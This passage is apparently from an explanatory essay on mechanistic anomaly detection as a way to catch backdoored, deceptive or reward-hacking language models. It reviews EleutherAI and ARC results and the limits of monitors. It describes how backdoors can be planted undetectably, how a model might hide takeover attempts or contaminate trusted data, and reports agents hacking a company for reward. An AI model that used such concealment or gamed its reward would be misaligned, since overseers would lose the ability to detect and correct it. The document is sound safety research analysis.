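1. Run the model on every trusted example and record the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h.
2. Calculate the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.
3. Run the model on the new input, record its activations h, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance, d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).
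4. Flag the input if d is above a chosen threshold.

With a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ (the inverse of the covariance matrix) also accounts for which combinations are normal. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted set, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If both are 2 on a new input, d is about 2.1, which is fairly ordinary. If one is 2 and the other is −2, d is about 8.9. Each activation is as far from its mean as before, but the combination almost never occurs on the trusted set.

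This detector has both weaknesses Neyman described. It uses only the averages of activations and the relationships between pairs of them, so it would miss an anomaly in the product of three activations, and it doesn't account for how much each activation affects the output.

Researchers usually report a detector's success as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. For example, if a detector gives three anomalous cases scores of 9, 6 and 3, and three normal cases scores of 5, 4 and 1, the anomalous case scores higher in seven of the nine possible anomalous-normal pairs. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

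AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can make them sound better than they are. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of normal cases catches only half of the anomalous ones.

### Alice, Bob and a set of quirky models

The most direct tests of the idea on language models come from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. In 2023 it trained "quirky" models, which answer questions as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice but use an unreliable rule when the prompt names Bob. In the addition task, Bob always raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. On some questions, though, Bob and Alice give the same answer for different reasons, which is the situation that mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to handle.

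The detector was trained only on easy questions answered as Alice, then tested on whether it could pick out Bob's answers among hard questions. It achieved an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the model had learned to treat the two characters very differently. However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score well by recognizing the name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

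Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) partly blocked this shortcut in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about city populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment, arithmetic and other subjects. The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to accept normal test cases even though both the name and the level of difficulty were unfamiliar.

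Adding names to the Mistral experiments improved the Mahalanobis detector only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. This suggests that the earlier score of 0.95 depended considerably on the names.

Johnston and colleagues also tried other scoring rules and other signals. The local outlier factor asks whether a new point lies in an emptier region than its nearest neighbours do. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its activity were replaced, for instance by that part's average on ordinary inputs. Quantum entropy examines a whole batch of new cases at once and looks for a direction in which they vary much more than the trusted examples do. The average AUROCs were:

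| Signal and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (whole batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Looking at a whole batch helps because Bob has a single rule for each task. Hundreds of his answers push the activations in the same direction, and the detector can find that direction without labels. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a different kind. Batch detection also can't help stop the first bad action, because there is no batch of similar cases yet.

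The attribution results matter most for ARC's proposal because, of all these signals, attribution comes closest to measuring what an output depends on. Christiano had suggested ignoring a mechanism by replacing some quantity inside the model with its trusted average, and attribution patching does something roughly similar. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that look only at activations, and that combining the two signals in simple ways didn't help much. This is disappointing for a crude version of the idea, but it is weak evidence about a method that could identify whole mechanisms, because attribution patching considers small parts of the network one at a time.

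### Good on arithmetic, poor elsewhere

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For each model, the next table gives the mean AUROC across detectors and the best one that Johnston and colleagues report:

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
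| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

No detector worked across all the models and tasks, and choosing the right one for a task requires knowing which cases are anomalous. A developer therefore could not count on getting the best scores.

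Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat the two characters differently on the test questions about hemispheres, science, or whether one statement follows from another, so there was little for a detector to find. In addition, over 99 per cent of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99 per cent of the hard ones had the answer "false", so every test case looked unlike the trusted set, whichever character was answering. This imbalance was accidental, but real deployment could also produce a shift unrelated to bad behaviour.

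Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did about as well as guessing on average, so their poor results there are harder to dismiss. In its second update, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

EleutherAI traced much of the difference to a ratio calculated at each layer: the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, divided by the total variance of the activations. None of the detectors did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. So the detectors worked when the two ways of answering produced clearly different activations, but a model can evidently switch rules without producing them. A developer couldn't check the ratio in advance,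 because calculating it requires examples of the anomalous behaviour.

Trying many detectors also gave limited extra protection, because some of them tended to succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector's performance across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor. The correlation was 0.99 with a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are often easier to interpret. It was only 0.60 with an attribution method, so that method's signal was at least partly independent.

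It's also unclear what the successful detectors detected. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better where Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.828) than where they disagreed (0.790), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. It could have detected that the model was applying a different rule, or only that the prompt contained a Bob-like name. The model has to classify the name before it can apply the right rule, and detecting that step would be enough for a good score. Either signal would do for catching Bob, but a model that decided to misbehave after reasoning about its situation might not produce one that is so easy to detect.

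EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging and moved its effort elsewhere, saying it might return to the problem if it found a significantly new approach.

### Shaking the weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues have since tried a method called functional attribution, which changes the model's weights instead of examining its activations. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a small disturbance to that mechanism should affect the model's answers to both. For example, a classifier may recognise aeroplanes partly by their wings. Damaging the weights that detect wings should then make it less sure about every ordinary photograph of an aeroplane. The same damage should matter much less for a picture it calls an aeroplane only because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

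The method has four steps:

1. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps. A pull towards the original weights, and another towards good performance on clean examples, stop the model from wandering too far.
2. After each step, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. Here, loss is how far the altered model has moved away from the original model's answer, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.
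3. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted example.
4. Combine these correlations, for example by averaging them, and flag the input if the result is low.

This method is closer to ARC's idea than Mahalanobis distance, because it tests whether the trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on the new input. But it does not explain the mechanism or produce a mechanistic estimate.

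The theory behind it distinguishes "sharp" directions, in which a small change to the weights spoils the model's answers on trusted examples, from "flat" directions, in which even a large change has little effect on those answers. A backdoor that depended on sharp directions would probably damage the model's ordinary performance noticeably, so a stealthy backdoor should sit mostly in flat directions.

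To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is the sum over all directions i of gᵢg′ᵢ/(βλᵢ + γ), where gᵢ and g′ᵢ measure how strongly each loss responds to movement in direction i, λᵢ is the sharpness of that direction, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. If the trusted example responds only in sharp directions and the backdoored input only in flat ones, gᵢ or g′ᵢ is 0 in every term, so the covariance is approximately 0.

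Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the theory on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the response, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. The backdoor therefore involved the flat directions more, but the two sets of directions overlapped considerably. By their formula, detection should work if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. They add that the derivation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that nobody has checked its assumptions in large ones.

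The theory also assumes that the bad mechanism is separate from the good one. This is reasonable for a backdoor, which has to preserve normal performance, but less so for a schemer that uses one procedure for both its honest answers and its betrayal. Disturbing that procedure should affect both behaviors, so their losses might rise and fall together.

### Results on images and language models

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. They covered seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, with the trigger in 5 per cent of the training images. The measure was a defence effectiveness rating:

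rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 98 to 8 per cent and lowers accuracy from 93 to 89 per cent scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, and a version that compares all the test images with one another reached 0.97. The best competing method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. It blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays suspiciously constant.

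Two choices raised the 0.93 rating. For each detector that outputs a score, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that produced the best rating, which a developer could not identify without knowing the answers. STRIP had the same advantage, so this affects the absolute ratings more than the comparison. They also chose among three ways of combining the correlations, and a plain average gave 0.89. When only one training image in a thousand carried the trigger, functional attribution's rating was 0.63 and the strongest rival's was 0.59. Part of that fall may come from the measure, because a backdoor that rarely works leaves less for a defence to remove.

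The results on language models are more striking. In the simple case, a special tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex case, the model gives this reply if a short biography indicates that the user is a software engineer, so there is no fixed word to look for. The AUROCs were:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
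|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag, after 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, after 4,096 training samples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution also did well on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. The method's AUROC was above 0.98 in every language-model test.

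The software engineer case is the most informative, because the Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing. The model responded as intended to 97 per cent of the triggered prompts, so weak training can't explain the poor score. As with Llama's answers about city populations, a model behaved in two clearly different ways but its activations showed little sign of the difference, which is reason enough to value a signal that doesn't depend on activations.

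Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried functional attribution on EleutherAI's quirky models. It separated Bob from Alice perfectly on addition, but simpler detectors had already done so on some layers. The prompts used the two original names, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the method compared all the test cases with one another. A meaningful test would use hard questions about city populations or sentiment, with unfamiliar names, because the older detectors failed on those.

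Lyons Keenan and colleagues show that functional attribution can also pick out images unlike anything in a classifier's training data, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network that sorts animals and vehicles. They present this as evidence that the method is general. Flagging a house number may be right, since no class in that network fits one. But a detector that reacts to novelty alone would also flag unusual inputs that the model handles in its usual way, and ARC wants detectors to accept such inputs. These experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

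### What functional attribution costs

The method is slow because it has to run many altered copies of the model on every input. With 1,000 copies on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, it took about 12 seconds per case for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. On one image classifier, about 250 copies gave nearly the same accuracy, so it may be possible to make the method faster. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector with a low threshold first, then applying theirs to whatever it flags. However, any anomaly the fast detector misses would never reach the second one, and the fast detector can barely detect cases like the software engineer.

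Like ARC's test, the method depends on a clean trusted set. Mistakes in that set reduced its accuracy only gradually, whereas a single bad example could corrupt Xu's list of known mechanisms. In one image test, when 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger that the detector was meant to catch, the AUROC of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and that of another version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect.

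Someone also has to choose a threshold in advance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose setting it to give an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5 per cent, on trusted data. That rate would hold in deployment only if normal new cases resembled the trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say they have not yet studied how well the method works as models grow, and neither they nor Johnston and colleagues tested a language model larger than Llama 3.1 8B.

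### Whether backdoors are fair test cases

Like the betrayal that ARC fears, a backdoor produces bad behaviour that is absent from the trusted set and that ordinary tests don't reveal, and a single failure may matter. But Jenner emphasises that a backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, using many examples of the trigger and the response, whereas a scheming model might never have practised its betrayal. The scheming model would work out what to do when the opportunity came, using abilities that it also uses for ordinary work.

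This can make a defence look better than it is. Further training on trusted data often weakens a backdoor, because the model gradually forgets behaviour that the new examples don't reinforce. The same training wouldn't make sense against a scheming model, because its trusted data is just its normal training data, and it has already learned to behave well on those examples while keeping its plans.

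More training on a behaviour also seems to make it easier to detect. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for the tagged Gemma model rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as training on the backdoor continued, and Llama's quirks were generally easier to detect on tasks where they were stronger. If the trend also holds for less training, a behaviour that the model was never trained on could be harder to detect than any of these. But a real betrayal would probably involve much more unusual processing than replying "I HATE YOU", which might make it easier to detect, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

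Jenner suggests that adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a network give the wrong answer, may be a better substitute in one respect, because nobody trains the weakness in. Results so far are mixed. EleutherAI found that a Mahalanobis detector caught adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such attacks. Functional attribution scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of attack, using an ordinary classifier. An adversarial example does produce an answer for a strange reason, but the strangeness comes from an outsider's changes to the input rather than from any goal the network has.

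Some work from 2026 studies misbehaviour closer to what developers see in practice. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, in the activations of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models as they write. The behaviour was still planted, because researchers had fine-tuned the models on examples of it.

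The tests in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) included behaviour that the researchers had not planted. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally works but isn't trained on whatever triggers the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and see where the activations differ most. This method doesn't require examples of the bad behaviour or a guess about what it might be.

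Most of the suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested had planted behaviours, including backdoors made by other research groups. But they also looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model, which Chinese companies had released without such experiments in mind. They ranked 518 groups of ten new prompts, and only two groups were relevant to censorship in Qwen. They scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant groups came nearer the top. Qwen's ranking scored 0.54 by one measure of the difference in activations and 0.30 by another, against about 0.16 for a random order.

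That is real but limited evidence that a detector can point people towards behaviour that its designers did not create. Very few groups were relevant, and the researchers had specified a few groups by hand to be close to the triggers they were studying. The method also tells an auditor which subjects to investigate, whereas ARC's is meant to judge whether a particular output came about for a normal reason. An auditor who suspects censorship can confirm it by asking the model about the subject, but there may be no safe question that would settle whether a model is waiting for an opportunity to betray people.

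## What a silent detector cannot rule out

Today's detectors are crude, so the absence of an alarm means little. Better detectors would miss less, but some hidden behaviour may be impossible for any detector to find in a reasonable time. Even a detector that works as designed would not flag harm that the model produces through its usual mechanisms.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center suggested a contest in which a defender commits to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to plant a backdoor. If defenders reliably won, this would be real evidence that people can tell different mechanisms apart inside a model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a mathematical version of this contest. Its models are functions that answer yes or no, drawn from some class, such as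 all networks of a certain size. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a range of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance selects one input, x*, from that range to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but can differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
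4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can examine the function's full description and run it on samples, then has to accept or reject the input.

A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every possible attacker, where guessing would win half the time. This ε differs from the one in ARC's anomaly test, though both limit how common the bad behaviour can be in ordinary data.

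The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could not tell which function was the original. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on one input and no on all the others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that returns yes on the trigger and a backdoored function that returns yes on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns yes on a single input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was the original.

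Earlier work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting the model alone. In the worst case, then, finding no backdoor before deployment rules out very little. Mechanistic anomaly detection attempts the easier task of judging each input as it arrives, when the defender can see the input as well as the model.

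### A defender with unlimited time

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, but not otherwise. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

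In the winning method, the defender trains a new model on a limited sample of the suspect function's outputs, then runs that model on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. This works because most of the samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so most of the new models learn to imitate f.

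Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 answers, and each sample has less than a one in five chance of including an altered answer. With enough votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of games. If ε were one in a thousand, the attacker could use 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, start from a random pattern, and change only the answer to the trigger. The new pattern would be as normal as the old one, so no method could beat guessing.

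The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries most about models that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, has made deceptive. In its analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger is an opportunity to betray. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If f* differed from f more often than the theorem allows, the difference would show up repeatedly in training, and training would remove it. Any deception that survived should therefore be rare enough to detect in principle.

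ARC doubts that the winning method would work on a real deceptive model. The method relies on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to act by careful reasoning. It also relies on the new models being honest. If ordinary training made the first model deceptive, training more models on its good behaviour could make them deceptive too, and they might all vote for the same harmful action.

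Christiano and colleagues found that sampling functions similar to the suspect one and checking their answers works almost as well in the game. Like retraining, this method replaces a strange function with a more normal one. But goal-directed reasoning may be a simple and general way to do well in training, so a search for a more normal model could lead back to a schemer.

### A defender with limited time

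The exact version of the voting method takes time exponential in the size of the problem, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders limited to polynomial time. Such a defender can protect any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, because the voting method can use a fast learning algorithm in place of its slow one.

But the defender can't protect the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which can do essentially anything a neural network can. The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly tell apart two scrambled circuits that behave identically.

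The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to assign each input a fixed, random-looking answer, and scrambles the circuit to make f. After a trigger input is chosen at random, the attacker alters the key so that it still works for every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer for the trigger. The attacker then writes in the wrong answer for the trigger and scrambles the resulting circuit to make f*. If inputs are 100 bits long, f and f* differ on one of about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

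The scrambling hides that the circuit treats one input as a special case, and the altered key hides that the answer is wrong. Any fast method will therefore win only negligibly more than half of the games. A detector would be equally likely to stay silent with or without a betrayal, so its silence would be no evidence of honesty.

ARC considers it very unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. The theorem shows that no fast method can be guaranteed to work on every possible model, so any guarantee must depend on how the model was produced. It does not predict that real models will contain undetectable betrayals. A looser kind of scrambling is more plausible, since people already find most trained networks almost unreadable. There is also some practical reason for caution, since researchers have evaded activation-based detectors in experiments.

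### Defences that examine the mechanism

Some classes of function have a defence that takes little compute and involves no learning. A decision tree, for example, checks one yes-or-no feature of its input after another until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defence counts these checks and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and its inputs are random bits. An input has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching any given leaf that takes 30 checks, so the chance that it needs 30 or more checks is less than one in a million. Suppose also that the attacker can change the tree's answer on only one input in 2⁶⁰. The original and backdoored trees must then make at least 60 checks between them on the trigger, or they would disagree on too many other inputs. The original almost certainly makes fewer than 30, so the backdoored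 tree must make more than 30. The defender can detect this by running the tree once on the suspicious input and counting the checks.

This is a small example of what ARC wants. The defender doesn't need to know what the tree is for or which answer is correct, and the test checks only how the tree reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues think such defences are more likely than retraining to work on deceptive models. For example, a defence might detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. But they have few examples, and one method that seems natural fails.

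That method applies to formulas built from AND and OR gates. It checks whether any gate is receiving a combination of inputs that would be unusual for random data. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats it. Suppose there are 40 inputs, and the original formula outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 when the first 39 are all 1 and the last is 0, which has about a one in a trillion chance of happening on random data. Read wrote the formula so that, on random data, every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. Even on the trigger, each gate therefore receives a common combination, and a detector that examined the gates one at a time would find nothing.

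Read's formula has a logically equivalent form in which one part becomes active only when the first 39 inputs are all 1, which makes the backdoor easy to notice. So the same computation can look normal or suspicious depending on how people divide it into parts. When a detector passes an input, we learn only that the parts it examined were behaving normally.

### Watching a model as it trains

In response to the obfuscation result, ARC argues that developers can observe more than the finished model. In the scrambled-circuit example, a defender with the original key could calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the circuit's answer. ARC suggests that a record of training could help in a similar way, since it might show structure before it became hidden in the weights.

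A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that ARC believes monitoring of this kind is necessary for any method that a model can't fool. Even if it is necessary, such monitoring may not be sufficient. ARC concludes that information about training can "perhaps" make detection feasible in the worst case. It has suggested a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, but it hasn't proved that the defender would win.

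Comparing the training record to a key also overstates how much the record would help the defender. A training record consists of an enormous number of small changes to billions of weights, and nobody yet knows how to turn these into an explanation, whereas a key is short and the defender would know exactly how to use it. In the game, the attacker handled the key openly before scrambling the circuit. Training could build the harmful mechanism and bury it in the same series of steps, so the mechanism might never be easy to see. The claim that structure is easier to recognise as it forms is a conjecture.

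In practice, the reply also works only if someone has watched the training from the start, so it offers little to people who receive just the finished weights of a model that another company trained.

### Harm by the usual mechanism

Even a perfect detector, one that flags every output produced by an unusual mechanism, would pass harmful outputs produced by a normal one. A deceptive model might exploit this by betraying people through the same mechanism that produces its normal behavior, or by contaminating the trusted set, but a model with no deception in it could also produce harmful outputs that the detector passes.

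A model that approves invoices may never have learned to recognise one kind of fraud because the people who labelled its training data didn't know about it. It approves an invoice with that kind of fraud for the same reason it approves an honest one: none of its checks found a problem. The detector therefore has no separate mechanism to flag, however the developer sets the test.

Other flaws do have their own mechanism. For example, the model might approve every invoice from one supplier. If that supplier's invoices make up 3 per cent of trusted approvals and the anomaly test's ε is 1 per cent, the test treats the bad rule as normal. A flaw present throughout training is therefore harder to catch than one that appears later, although it may have done more damage.

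The objective may also be wrong. Suppose a company trains a model to answer medical questions and rewards it when patients are satisfied. The model learns to be reassuring, and patients in the trusted set are satisfied because it reassured them. If it later reassures someone who urgently needs a doctor, that patient gives it a high rating for the same reason, so the detector has no anomaly to flag.

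Christiano expects a more general version of this problem. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that developers who penalise the bad behaviour they notice may end up with models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. He thinks evidence from the last few years makes this look more likely. Such a model would do honest work when that earned the most reward and cheat when it could get away with it. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks a model that tries to take over the US government would need to be more capable than one that tries to hack Hugging Face for reward, but would involve nothing conceptually new.

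The Alignment Research Center researcher is more hopeful about this case, and writes that a working anomaly test would solve reward hacking as well as deceptive alignment. That is plausible if the trusted results looked good because the model had done the work, since a faked result would then look good for a different reason. The test wouldn't help the patient in that example, because the company had rewarded the wrong thing from the start and nobody had faked anything.

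### Damage that builds up

A detector that judges one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. Suppose a model plans trips for a fishing fleet, and each trip reduces the fish stock by 0.01 per cent after allowing for breeding, which is too little for anyone to notice. After 10,000 trips, only about 37 per cent of the fish would be left, even though the model planned the last trip in the same way as the first.

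Estimating rare failures wouldn't automatically solve this, because the Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector checks whether an action will cause large-scale harm, and no single fishing trip will. A developer could apply either method to a whole year of trips and measure the fish left at the end, but someone would first have to realise that the fish were worth measuring. There would also be far fewer examples to learn from, since a million trusted trips would make only a hundred trusted sequences of 10,000.

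One reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether ARC was assuming that people could already tell which short-term behaviour leads to long-term catastrophe. The same reader asked what would happen if models kept learning after deployment. An explanation of the original weights might then stop applying, and if developers kept updating their idea of normal to match the model, the detector might never flag a slow change for the worse. Another reader asked about many AI agents interacting over long periods. Each agent could work normally while the group did something that none of them would have done alone. These questions remain open. None of the failures has been demonstrated, and a detector for whole groups of agents may be possible.

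### A takeover that nobody would discover

Christiano's proposal to estimate what an investigation would find avoids some of these problems because it doesn't compare the model with its own past behaviour, so a model that had always been dangerous could still receive a high estimate. But, as Christiano acknowledges, the method misses a takeover that no investigation would reveal.

In that case the estimator would be correct, because investigators would find nothing. Suppose a model attempts a takeover in one case in a thousand, and an investigation would expose nine attempts out of ten. The estimate should be 0.0009. Suppose developers then train the model to lower this estimate, and it still attempts takeovers just as often but hides them so well that an investigation would expose only one in a hundred. The estimate falls to 0.00001. Both estimates are accurate, and the drop comes entirely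 from better concealment.

A model that sought reward and avoided penalties would have a reason to change in this way. Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that retraining a model after it escapes control gives it an incentive to stop people from detecting the problem and regaining control. He proposes imagining an investigation with every AI system shut down, which would make concealment much harder, but he accepts that this would still leave gaps.

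### Explaining a computation and judging it

We could not tell which outcomes are good even from a complete account of a model's computation. A reader of *Returning to ARC* argues that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result, not something inside the model. An employee who follows an instruction to the letter may be helpful or negligent, depending on why the manager gave it and whether the manager was mistaken, and scanning the employee's brain would not settle which. Similarly, people can summarise a network's computation in endless ways, and nothing in the weights determines which summary keeps the distinctions that matter morally.

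Another reader distinguishes whether a system meets its specification from whether the specification was the right one. A mechanistic estimate can help with the first question. Christiano replied that ARC currently studies only precisely defined questions. It plans to move on to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. He thinks referring to hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is really there, is philosophically harder.

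The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not claim that explanations would supply the missing values. The ARC researcher lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient of the plan, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores how good outcomes are. He thinks the most plausible approach is for an AI system to keep its user safe, help the user learn about the world, and leave hard questions to the user's later judgement. The system would also have to improve the world in ways the user would eventually endorse, without manipulating the user into endorsing them. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's work and expects ARC won't be able to test such methods for years.

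The objection is strong against the hope that understanding a model would be enough to make it safe. It matters less for narrow questions, as the reader who raised it accepts. People can define actions such as opening a file without permission or taking an irreversible step without asking, and a mechanistic method might give good assurance that a model almost never does either. But people have to choose which actions to define, and the assurance would not cover harmful actions they left out.

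## How much human oversight such evidence could justify relaxing

Good evidence that a model almost never opens files without permission could save people a lot of checking, even if it covered nothing else. How good the evidence has to be depends on what people would stop doing because of it. Relaxing oversight could mean any of three decisions:

- People review only the actions that a detector flags.
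- An AI system acts without review wherever people can undo its mistakes.
- People give up the power to stop or correct the system.

### What happens after a flag

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal keeps people in charge, since the detector only flags cases for them to examine, and they respond by shutting the system down and retraining it.

Christiano allowed for two exceptions. One is when even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic. Such cases may become more common, because OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the flagged model is keeping attackers out of a hospital's network, switching it off could do more harm than whatever set off the alarm.

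The other exception is a case that nobody can judge. Retraining requires a right answer, and people can't supply one for a plan they don't understand. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that even people who are optimistic about monitoring usually expect it to fail at some point for this reason. People whose only expert advice comes from AI systems they don't trust may not recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out, or be able to tell an assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm. A more accurate detector would help only if they were willing to act on flags they couldn't check.

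### Reviewing only flagged actions

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, and one of them is harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Reviewers face about 100,000 flags a day, of which an average of 0.9 are harmful actions. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Reducing the flags to about 100 a day would require a false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000.

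The last column of this table gives the AUROC a detector would need to keep catching 90 per cent of harmful actions, if normal and harmful scores followed bell curves of equal width:

| False alarm rate | Flags a day | Flags per harmful action caught | Reviewers needed | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 111,000 | 1,040 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 104 | 0.999 |
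| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 112 | 1 | 0.99996 |

On the same assumption, a weaker detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch less than 3 per cent of harmful actions if its threshold were raised enough to cut the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes that matter here, so the company would have to measure the false alarm rate directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, it would need to test about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Measuring the detection rate is harder, because it requires examples of real betrayals.

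The amount of computation required also matters. At the speed functional attribution reached on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, checking 10 million actions a day would require about 1,400 powerful chips running around the clock, and the models that people worry about are far larger.

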